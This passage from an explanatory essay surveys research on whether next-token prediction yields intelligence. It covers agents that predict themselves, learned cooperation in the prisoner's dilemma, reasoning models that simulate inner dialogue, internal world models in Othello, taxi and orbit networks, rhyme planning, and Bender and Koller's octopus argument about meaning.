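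People can also use knowledge they cannot state. A goalkeeper may dive the right way for a penalty without being able to say what gave the striker away. A question-and-answer test would miss this ability.

Training on text may not teach a machine to use its predictions of other agents. A language model learns what a writer would probably put next, and people who write about games often describe bad moves. To test whether a machine can use its predictions, researchers need to score its actions.

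### An agent that predicts itself

Games between learning programs involve predicting another agent, but they are difficult for ordinary reinforcement learning, which favours whatever earned a reward in the past. When the opponent is also learning, a move that worked before may stop working. The opponent may also be predicting the program, so the program needs some model of what the opponent expects it to do.

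*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mathematical theory of agents in this position. Most of the team belongs to Agüera y Arcas's group at Google, and he and Marcus Hutter are co-authors. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, predicts the world but treats its own choices as coming from outside that world. The agent in the new theory predicts its own actions along with everything else.

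It does this by assigning weights to possible "universes". Each universe is a program that generates the agent's whole history, including what it does and what it observes. For a single round of a game in which two players can cooperate or defect, the weights might be:

| Universe | Weight |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 |
| Both defect | 0.4 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0.1 |
| Only the other player cooperates | 0.1 |

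Before choosing, the agent gives the other player a 50% chance of cooperating. When the agent considers cooperating, it sets aside the universes in which it defects. The remaining universes have a weight of 0.4 where the other player cooperates and 0.1 where the other player defects, so the chance that the other player cooperates rises to 80%. When the agent considers defecting, the same calculation lowers the chance to 20%. An agent that kept its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about everything else would put the chance at 50% in either case.

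An agent could have reason to expect this kind of match, since the two players may be copies of the same AI model or may have arrived separately at the same solution to a problem. Meulemans and colleagues also appeal to simplicity. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe one player, two different players take about 2,000, but two identical ones take a little over 1,000 because the description can reuse the same program. An agent that gives shorter programs more weight, as Solomonoff's predictor does, will therefore favour any particular universe with matching players over one with two different players of the same complexity.

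There is a proof that weights based on simplicity always link an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about the rest of the universe. Each universe with two different players gets less weight than one with two matching players, but there are many more ways for players to differ than to match, so the agent can't conclude that the next player it meets is probably similar. It still has to learn from experience what sort of player it is facing.

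Two agents who predict each other also risk an endless regress, in which each must predict the other's prediction of its own prediction. If each agent's list of possible universes includes the real one, the theory avoids this regress, and each agent's predictions become accurate as it gains experience. But the real universe contains the other agent, whose behaviour depends on its own list. Adding a missing possibility to one agent's list can therefore change the other agent's behaviour and leave the first list incomplete again. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a consistent set of predictions that all the agents can use together.

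No computer can run these ideal agents, and the proof assumes that they all consult the same source of predictions. The authors expect practical versions to violate the condition that the list includes the real universe, and they do not know how much this would reduce accuracy. Even the ideal agent can get stuck in one way of behaving. If it believes that any change in its behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a bad universe, it will never change and so never discover its mistake. The authors prove that for any fixed way of behaving, some set of beliefs would make the agent keep to it.

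### Should similar players cooperate?

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability p, and you treat your own choice as evidence of theirs. If you cooperate, you get 3 with probability p and otherwise nothing, so you expect 3p. If you defect, you get 1 with probability p and 5 with probability 1 − p, so you expect 5 − 4p. Cooperation is better when 3p > 5 − 4p, which means p is greater than 5/7, or about 71%.

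| Chance that the other player matches you | Expected from cooperating | Expected from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 5/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The probability p can exceed 5/7 even if you think the other player probably isn't your copy. Suppose there is a chance s that they are an exact copy, and that anyone else is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Then p = s + (1 − s)/2, which exceeds 5/7 whenever s exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. The threshold for p depends on the payoffs, and with the 3, 2, 1 and 0 that Meulemans and colleagues use in their example, it is 3/4.

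This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, under which an agent should take the action it would be most glad to learn it had taken. Causal decision theorists, such as David Lewis, hold that an agent should consider only what its action would bring about. Your choice doesn't affect the other player's, even if the two are very likely to match. If the other player has a chance q of cooperating, your expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from defecting. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + q, whatever q is.

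A causal decision theorist can agree that two copies who cooperate end up richer than two who defect, but still point out that each cooperating copy would have got 5 instead of 3 by defecting while the other cooperated. An evidential decision theorist will reply that no exact copy gets the 5, because whatever leads one to defect leads the other to defect too.

Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential view. They argue that a decision is part of the universe, not an intervention from outside it, so an agent should not ignore the evidence its own choice provides. They add that this approach allows forms of cooperation that causal reasoning rules out, and that it suits today's AI models, which estimate how likely one thing is given another. These two practical reasons may help an engineer choose a design, but they do not answer the causal theorist's objection.

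The dispute also matters for the prediction thesis. Two agents could assign the same weights to the same universes and still choose differently in this game, if one reasons evidentially and the other causally, and their shared predictions would not determine which of them is right.

Researchers could test whether real models behave as the mathematical theory suggests by telling copies of a language model whether they are playing against another copy or a different model. If the models cooperated more with similar opponents, even in unfamiliar games, that would suggest they use information about themselves to predict others. Cooperation in the standard game would be weaker evidence, because a model might only be repeating what people have written about this well-known puzzle.

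### Cooperation through extortion

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested a related idea with small neural networks. All seven authors, including Agüera y Arcas, belong to the same Google group. Their networks played the prisoner's dilemma in games of 100 rounds. In each round, both players received 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 2 and the other player received −1.

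Each learning network played half its games against another learner and half against a simple program defined by five randomly chosen probabilities. One was the program's chance of cooperating in the first round, and the other four were its chances of cooperating after each possible result of the previous round. The network wasn't told which kind of opponent it had and had to infer this "in context", from the moves so far, with its internal numbers fixed during the game.

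The researchers train networks by two methods, a standard form of reinforcement learning and one they call predictive policy improvement. The second method starts by training a network to predict the next action, observation and reward, using 200,000 games between random programs. To choose a move, the network simulates the next 15 rounds and estimates the reward from each option. The software then shifts the predicted probabilities towards the move with the higher estimate. An estimated reward 15 points higher improves a move's odds by only 16%, but the researchers repeatedly retrain the network on the games it has played, so it learns to predict its own improved play and build on it.

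With both methods, the learners ended up cooperating with each other in runs from ten random starting points. They ended up defecting if they trained only against other learners, or if the researchers identified the opponent at the start of each game, so that the learners didn't need to infer its strategy.

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation by a kind of extortion. An opponent can exploit a network that learns to adapt to it. Suppose an extortionist always defects after you defect, but cooperates 60% of the time after you cooperate. If you always defect, you soon get 0 a round. If you always cooperate, you average 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 a round, so you do better by cooperating. The extortionist averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, which is more than the 1 it would get if you both always cooperated.

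To test the explanation, the researchers trained networks in stages:

1. They trained a network against the random programs only, and it learned to find a good response to each opponent within a game.
2. They froze that network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one. With standard reinforcement learning it earned about 1.25 a round, and with the predictive method about 0.9.
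3. They trained two extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and over time both became more cooperative.

The third stage was less reliable with standard reinforcement learning, where some pairs started to cooperate and later fell back into defection.

These networks have some functional theory of mind, because they use what they infer about an opponent to choose their moves. But half their opponents are defined by five probabilities and have no beliefs or desires, so the experiment shows that a network can identify a strategy, which is much less than understanding a mind. If other researchers found the same result in richer games and with large language models, it would show that agents can learn to cooperate without anyone programming them to, as long as they meet varied opponents and have to infer what kind of opponent each one is.

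The result gives the prediction thesis only partial support. The networks trained by standard reinforcement learning also learned to cooperate in the main experiment, without being trained to predict their opponents' moves. And without the reward-based adjustment in favour of better moves, the predictive networks would have kept playing like the random programs they first learned to imitate.

### A debate inside one model

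Reasoning models often write words such as "wait" and "but" while working through a problem. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that these models reason better because they simulate a conversation between different points of view. The paper connects this proposal to the social brain hypothesis and to older theories of human thought as an inner dialogue. Agüera y Arcas and three of his four co-authors list the same Google group among their affiliations.

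The researchers compared the written reasoning of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with that of models built from the same base but trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning covered 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects. The researchers used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify whether each piece of reasoning contained conversational behaviour. Its classifications matched a human rater's fairly well, with an average agreement of 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

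The reasoning models showed much more of this behaviour, even after controlling for the problem and the length of the text. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the share of answers containing each behaviour.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Changing to another point of view | 21.3 | 37.8 |
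| Reconciling opposing views | 19.1 | 34.4 |

These behaviours were also more common on harder problems. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 generated an objection to its own assumption about a molecule, then an alternative. DeepSeek-V3 worked through the same problem without correcting itself and gave a wrong answer.

Comparisons like these can't show that conversation improves reasoning, because hard problems might cause both more conversation and more effort. Kim and colleagues therefore took a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and strengthened an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise in conversation, and accuracy improved. They also used reinforcement learning to train small models on an arithmetic puzzle. Although they rewarded only correct answers and the right format, the models' outputs began to include self-questioning and changes of perspective. Models first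 trained on dialogues improved faster, especially early in reinforcement learning, than models first trained on monologues.

The experiment with dialogues and monologues is the most useful test of the paper's claim because it varies the form of the reasoning. But it would be decisive only if the monologues contained as many checks and alternatives as the dialogues did. When a person adding up a bill stops to ask herself whether a figure is right, we would normally call this checking, not a conversation between two people. Reasoning models may benefit mainly from the checking, and write it as dialogue because people so often question and correct each other in the models' training text.

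If the results hold up in other models and with human judges, they would show that a conversational style helps models reason, but not that the models understand other people. Every voice in the written reasoning has access to the same text, so none can hold a belief that the others know to be false. Priya's mistake about the tin, by contrast, depends on her not knowing something the reader has been told.

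The results also suggest that pretraining was not enough to bring out this behaviour. The models trained only to follow instructions rarely showed it, whether they had 8 billion or 671 billion parameters. They had presumably learned from ordinary text how people argue, but in the arithmetic experiment, rewarding correct answers led models to argue with themselves.

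## Board games, taxi routes and orbits: what a predictor learns about its world

It is hard to tell whether a network trained on ordinary text has a world model or only a collection of shortcuts, because nobody can write down the process that produces the text. Researchers have therefore trained Transformers on sequences from worlds they understand completely, such as a board game, the streets of Manhattan and simulated solar systems.

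### Reading and changing a network's internal state

As a Transformer processes a sequence, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to identify some fact from these numbers. To find out whether a network that processes chess moves tracks the white queen, they would record its activations in thousands of positions and label each record with the queen's square. They would train the probe on most of the records, then test it on the rest.

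A probe can succeed even if the network hasn't learned to track the queen's position. Even an untrained network preserves some information about its input, so researchers need to run the same probe on one for comparison. A complicated probe might also compute the queen's square from the moves. The network may also carry the information without using it.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the encoded position. The researchers change the activations so that the probe's output places the queen on a different square, then let the network finish its calculation. If the predicted moves now fit a queen on the new square, the encoded position affects the network's output.

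### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues applied both methods to the game of Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Four discs fill the centre at the start, so a list of moves needs only 60 different tokens, one for each remaining square.

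The researchers gave their network, Othello-GPT, only lists of moves. It had no rules or picture of the board, and nothing in the lists indicated that the square C4 is next to B4. The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on roughly 110,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

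Memorisation can't explain this. The researchers removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, from the training data and retrained the network. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% or so for an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer misclassified only 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

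For the intervention, Li and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished games and changed one square of the board encoded in the network's activations. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the change. They repeated the test on 1,000 boards that legal play could never produce, so no game in the training data could have supplied the right moves. The average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the change.

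Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network's representation of the board was simpler than it had seemed. They trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, and accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. This representation suits the task, because the rules are the same for both colours and only the player whose turn it is can move. The first linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong distinction, so a failed probe is poor evidence that a network lacks the information.

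Nanda and colleagues could now change a disc's owner by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which left only 0.10 errors per case. They also found that, from about the middle of a game, the network sometimes computed the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the board does not fully explain its predictions. Late in the game few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changed the predictions at that stage, which suggests that the network uses both a model of the board and some shortcuts.

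Othello-GPT was a single small network, but in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board layout from the models with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested networks on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or north-east. One network trained on the shortest routes between places where taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers. A second trained on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic. A third trained on random walks.

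All three networks did extremely well by the usual measures. Their top prediction was a legal turn almost 100% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Probes identified the taxi's current intersection in at least 91% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect-4 to show why legal next moves are a weak test of whether a predictor keeps track of the board. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full. Researchers have to look at longer continuations instead, such as how many more discs each column will take.

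They did this for the taxis with two tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. If two routes lead to different situations, some continuations are legal after only one of them. The shortest-route network found 20% of these, and the random-walk network found nearly all.

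The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They generated 6,400 routes and added a false street only when no real one could account for a turn. The map had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they drew a second map from correct routes, altering turns at random at the same rate as the network's errors. The second map looked much more like Manhattan.

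The weakness mattered when the taxi had to take a detour. The researchers replaced some of the network's turns, chosen at random, with other legal turns. When they replaced 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, it fell to 8%. The random-walk network did far better, and 74% of its routes were still valid when the researchers replaced 75% of turns.

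On the same tests, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well, but the version trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced it away from its preferred moves. Championship games leave out most of the positions that the rules allow, just as shortest routes leave out most of the wrong turns a driver could make, so a network trained on either has little chance to learn about what is missing.

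### A good map and a lost taxi

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's activations and found that the network contained an accurate map after all. From the activations, they could identify 99.6% of intersections at least nine times out of ten. Probes also predicted which intersection a turn would lead to, with 89% accuracy at intersections left out of their training.

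Beckmann and colleagues then edited the taxi's encoded position in cases where the taxi was one turn from its destination. They changed the position to another intersection from which a different turn would reach the same destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network gave the correct turn for the new position. It never gave that turn without the edit, and gave it only 8% of the time when they substituted a random intersection. The network also encoded the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this encoding, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

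The false streets appeared because the network lost track of the taxi's position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections with only 1,600 numbers at each layer, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. If the signal for the taxi's real position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there instead. This happened mainly late in long rides, when the taxi was still far from its destination. Training rides typically began 9 moves from their destination, but the rides used to draw the map typically began 32 moves away.

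When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Success with detours at three turns in four rose only from 63% to 72%, however, so correcting the position did not remove every problem. The networks trained on more efficient routes had a more basic weakness:

| Measure | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with random changes | Random walks |
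|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection recovered by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Long rides without an illegal turn | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Rides completed despite frequent detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The earlier conclusion that the networks lacked a coherent map therefore seems right for the first two and wrong for the third. A network with a bad map and a network that gets lost on a good map can make the same illegal turns, so researchers could not have told them apart without looking inside the networks.

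The networks in the last two columns have the same design and 1.5 billion parameters each, so size doesn't explain the difference. But the random-walk network also had about three times as many training routes, so the variety of the routes may not be the only cause. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers also helped considerably on the taxi task, while making each layer wider hardly helped. It proposes training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. When Beckmann and colleagues tested this method on a smaller random-walk network, the probe's accuracy in recovering the next intersection rose from 82% to 95%.

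### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

A street map is a fairly direct summary of where taxis go. A law of physics is further removed from the data, since a record of a planet's positions does not include the forces acting on it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect fit.

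The researchers then tested whether the network could apply what it had learned to a related problem, predicting the force between a star and a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers continued training the network on orbits from our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force poorly at the other points.

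In a larger test, the researchers trained the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not depend on distance, whereas under Newton's law doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

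A planet's mass can hardly be inferred from its path, because a light planet and a heavy one follow nearly the same orbit. The force on the heavy one is greater, though, so the test might seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in the larger test by supplying two force values from each system they tested. Since the masses within a system stay the same, the network then only had to apply the right dependence on distance. The researchers also tried 100 other small tasks based on simple quantities calculated from the planets' positions, velocities and masses. The network often gave different answers for systems in nearly the same state, and similar answers for systems in very different states.

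### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this failure, beginning with the tokens. The earlier network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each one as a separate token, so at the start of training it represented two neighbouring positions as no more alike than two on opposite sides of the star. The network learned only a rough version of the geometry, and without accurate distances it could not calculate forces reliably.

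Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the training data so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors. They also varied how many earlier positions a network could see. Two are enough to apply Newton's method:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the star. For example, a planet might move in a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the star's pull at that distance is also 1. If the time step is 0.2 and the planet has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0), a straight line would take it next to (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull subtracts 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199). This matches the true position to three decimal places.

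Johannes Kepler had predicted orbits differently, decades before Newton, by treating each one as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. A network that sees many earlier positions can do something similar by fitting an ellipse to them and following it round. The probes indicated that the networks switched from one method to the other as the researchers let them see more:

| Earlier positions available | R² for reading the force | R² for reading the shape of the ellipse |
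|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks given more positions also predicted more accurately, probably because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force estimated from two points. Liu and colleagues had to accept worse predictions to get a network whose activations encoded the force precisely.

This fits poorly with Sutskever's claim that a network understands more as it predicts better. If a passing object knocked a planet onto a new path, a network using Newton's method could continue from two positions after the collision, but a network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would be using mostly positions from the old path. For similar reasons, Liu and colleagues expect force-based models to do better in unfamiliar situations, though they call this speculation. Their orbits were simpler than those in the earlier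 study, with one planet at a time and the same star throughout. Their evidence comes from probes, which show that force can be read from the network's activations but not that the network uses it to predict.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Next-token training does not limit a network to looking one step ahead, although a program can choose a legal next move in the Connect-4 example without looking any further. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as it wrote rhyming verse. Before the model began a line, its activations represented words that could end it with a rhyme, and these candidates influenced the words leading up to the ending. In a couplet quoted in *Inside Anthropic's Haiku*, the first line ends with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit".

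Ordinary pretraining can teach a network to do this. A poet who plans to end a line with "rabbit" will choose different words earlier in the line than one who plans to end it with "habit". A network that has already narrowed down the ending can therefore predict the middle of the line better, which lowers its log loss.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other models do the same. According to *The Cathedral and the Stones*, an essay that summarises the work, the researchers found this kind of planning in several families of models, including some models with only a billion parameters. When they added the internal pattern for a particular rhyme at the end of one line, the words throughout the next line changed to lead up to that rhyme. A reader of the essay objects that most of the evidence for such abilities comes from Anthropic, which sells the model,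 and has not been peer reviewed. Maar and colleagues presented their work at a peer-reviewed conference, so the objection is weaker for rhymes than for Anthropic's other findings.

### Why equally good predictors can differ

These results are compatible because training data can settle some parts of a predictor's model of the world and leave others open. Two taxi networks could have internal maps that match on every street in the training routes but differ on one alley that no route uses. They assign the same probabilities to every turn in the training data, so their log loss is identical, and more routes of the same kind would give no reason to prefer either network. But if a detour sends the taxi towards the alley, only one of them will correctly predict whether it can get through.

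In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues connect this to what statisticians call the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data about equally well. Factors other than accuracy, including the network's design and how the researchers present the data, determine which of these models the network learns.

Next-token training also does less to make a network distinguish situations that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained an Othello network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but still produced one with exactly the right set of legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the random-walk taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar internal patterns. They point out that this can be useful, because a taxi that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn and may recover its position soon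 afterwards. The network had also learned to tell the individual intersections apart, so the grouping alone does not show that it lacks a map.

Vafa and colleagues prove in the taxi study that if a network predicts perfectly, identifying exactly the legal next tokens after *every* legal sequence, then it allows exactly the sequences the world allows. This makes Sutskever's argument precise for worlds with a finite number of states. But the condition includes sequences that never appear in training. The result also concerns only outputs, so something like Block's giant table could satisfy it without containing anything we would call a map.

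Language models show a similar gap between solving a problem and keeping track of a situation. In the same study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about how three people were seated when the clues allowed only one answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often gave different answers for each set about which further clues were possible. It scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency, and none of the eight models tested scored above 0.53. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may be more consistent.

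A defender of the prediction thesis can call the failures on detours failures of prediction, as with GPT-4's cipher errors. This answer works well for the taxis, because the network with the better map also handled a wider range of routes. The orbits are harder to explain this way, unless the defender also counts predictions about collisions and other events that the researchers did not test. The claim that intelligence is prediction then depends on how a system would predict in untested situations, which a score on familiar data cannot establish.

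### People's models are partial too

People also rely on models that work only within limits. A commuter may drive the same route for years and get lost when the police close one street. Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but they did not explain the orbits or help with other problems about motion. Kepler was clearly intelligent, so an incomplete or shallow world model cannot by itself show that a network is unintelligent.

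This reply is effective against critics who demand a complete model of the world, but the failures still matter. A lost commuter usually realises that she is lost and can look at a street sign or ask someone, whereas the taxi networks could get new information only through the turns they made. We also don't know how large the difference between people and networks is, because none of these experiments gave people the same task. A person who had learned Manhattan only from millions of lists of turns might draw some impossible streets too.

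## The octopus thought experiment: can text alone teach meaning?

The taxi network that learned a good map of Manhattan had no way to connect the map to real streets. The same lists of turns could have described corridors in a palace, and the network would have learned exactly the same thing. Some critics think that a language model's words lack a connection to the world in the same way. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made this case with a story about an octopus. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.)

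### The octopus and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and never sees the islands, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

At first A notices nothing, because most of their messages are small talk. Then she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B used to reply "Cool idea, great job!" to messages with similar wording, so the octopus sends that. A is satisfied, though only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from the couple of sticks she has. Bender and Koller think the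 octopus could not help, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

In December 2019 they tried her question on GPT-2, a large language model of the time. The output was "You're not going to get away with this!" A longer prompt produced advice to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store.

### The argument

The argument behind the story has three steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form, such as marks or sounds, and something outside language. For Bender and Koller, this is what the speaker intends to communicate.
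2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. They compare it to a model that is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing what any program does, and then asked to run one. They concede that real code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with correct outputs, so a suitably equipped learner could get some of the missing information. English text has something similar, since people often write down a question with its answer, or an action with its result.

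The third step is false if it means that text carries no information about the world. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, and it still learned to represent the board. Text does leave something out, though. The octopus could learn from the cable that left is the opposite of right and that most people write with their right hand. But people in a perfect mirror image of our world would send exactly the same messages, so the octopus could not learn from any amount of text which side of a real body is the left.

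Whether this matters depends on the first step, which treats the link to the world as part of meaning. The octopus does not know what "left" means if knowing that requires being able to point left, but it may know it very well if all that is required is knowing how left relates to everything else.

The bear story requires a stronger claim than that the octopus can't recognise a stick, because it could give A good advice without that ability. Advice about sharpening a stick depends on how sticks, points and bears affect one another, which people describe in text. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) warns that later papers have cited Bender and Koller's argument as if it were a finding about how well particular models perform. Bender and Koller invited some of this confusion by also predicting that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

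### A web with nothing beneath it

Agüera y Arcas rejects the first step. In the eighth chapter of his book, published by Antikythera, he argues that "things acquire meaning only in relation to each other". His simplest example is Word2Vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers and is never told what any word refers to. It guesses a hidden word by adding up the lists for the four words on each side, then adjusts those lists so that the total comes closer to the hidden word's list.

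A version with two numbers per word shows how arithmetic can express relations between words. Suppose "king" is (9, 1), "queen" is (9, 9) and "man" is (1, 1). Subtracting "king" from "queen" leaves (0, 8), and adding "man" gives (1, 9), where we would expect to find "woman". In the real program, nobody decides what each number stands for, and the regularities come from the text.

Critics object that a banana is more than its connections to words such as "yellow" and "mushy". It also has a flavour and a texture, and it may remind someone of a dessert on a first date. Agüera y Arcas answers that these are learned associations too. The smell of a banana activates certain brain cells, and the person has learned to connect that activity with the sight of a banana and with the word. Grounding is whatever connects a word or internal state to the thing it is about. Agüera y Arcas compares the demand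 for it to the old belief that the Earth must rest on the back of a turtle.

This is a good case for thinking that meaning consists of relations, but the banana is a poor example of how relations between *words* could be enough. The smell of a real banana triggers some of the associations he describes, and a model trained only on text cannot smell. In an earlier essay, *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Agüera y Arcas (2022) pointed to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but wrote vividly about colours. Pink made her think of a baby's cheek. Her example shows how much language can teach a person about a missing sense, but she also knew from touch what a cheek feels like.

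He explains that LaMDA translated from Turkish by matching two similarly shaped clouds of words, which raises a different problem for Bender and Koller. They had conceded that if models trained on separate texts in two languages translated as well as models trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. The other possibility they gave was that accurate translation does not require understanding.

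That possibility fits the method Agüera y Arcas describes. Someone with two maps of the same city, labelled in two scripts she can't read, could match the streets by their layout without knowing which city it was. The match would show that the maps share a structure, but it would not connect either map to a place.

Agüera y Arcas chose Turkish because the sentence would not give the nurse's sex, but LaMDA mistakenly wrote "her". He explains that the model had picked up a pattern in how people write about nurses. Such patterns can differ from the facts. Bender and Koller's example is that most dogs have four legs, but writers rarely mention it.

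*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers better evidence against the octopus argument. It reports that the numbers a language model uses for words can be mapped onto those a vision model uses for images, accurately enough to retrieve visual concepts from text. Bender and Koller had said that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects. If the two sets of numbers have a similar structure, an octopus with enough unlabelled photographs might be able to do so. But if researchers need labelled pictures to find the mapping, the labels supply the connection between words and objects. Even without labels, the octopus would need the photographs, so it would not be learning from text alone.

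### Meaning without reference

Reference is the connection between a word and what it stands for. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that the octopus story assumes reference determines meaning. They argue that a concept's meaning comes from its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other concepts. Van Duijn and colleagues give "justice" and "prime number" as examples of concepts that nobody learns by perceiving the thing itself. People can learn from definitions and arguments alone that seven is prime and eight is not.

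An older argument also separates meaning from reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but a person can understand both phrases without knowing that. The philosopher Gottlob Frege said that the phrases have the same reference but different senses. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that whether models grasp meaning depends partly on whether meaning includes sense as well as reference.

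Conceptual role does not solve the problem of left and right, since the two words would have the same roles in the mirror world. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they claim only that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. They also object to judging a model by its training data, and argue that researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

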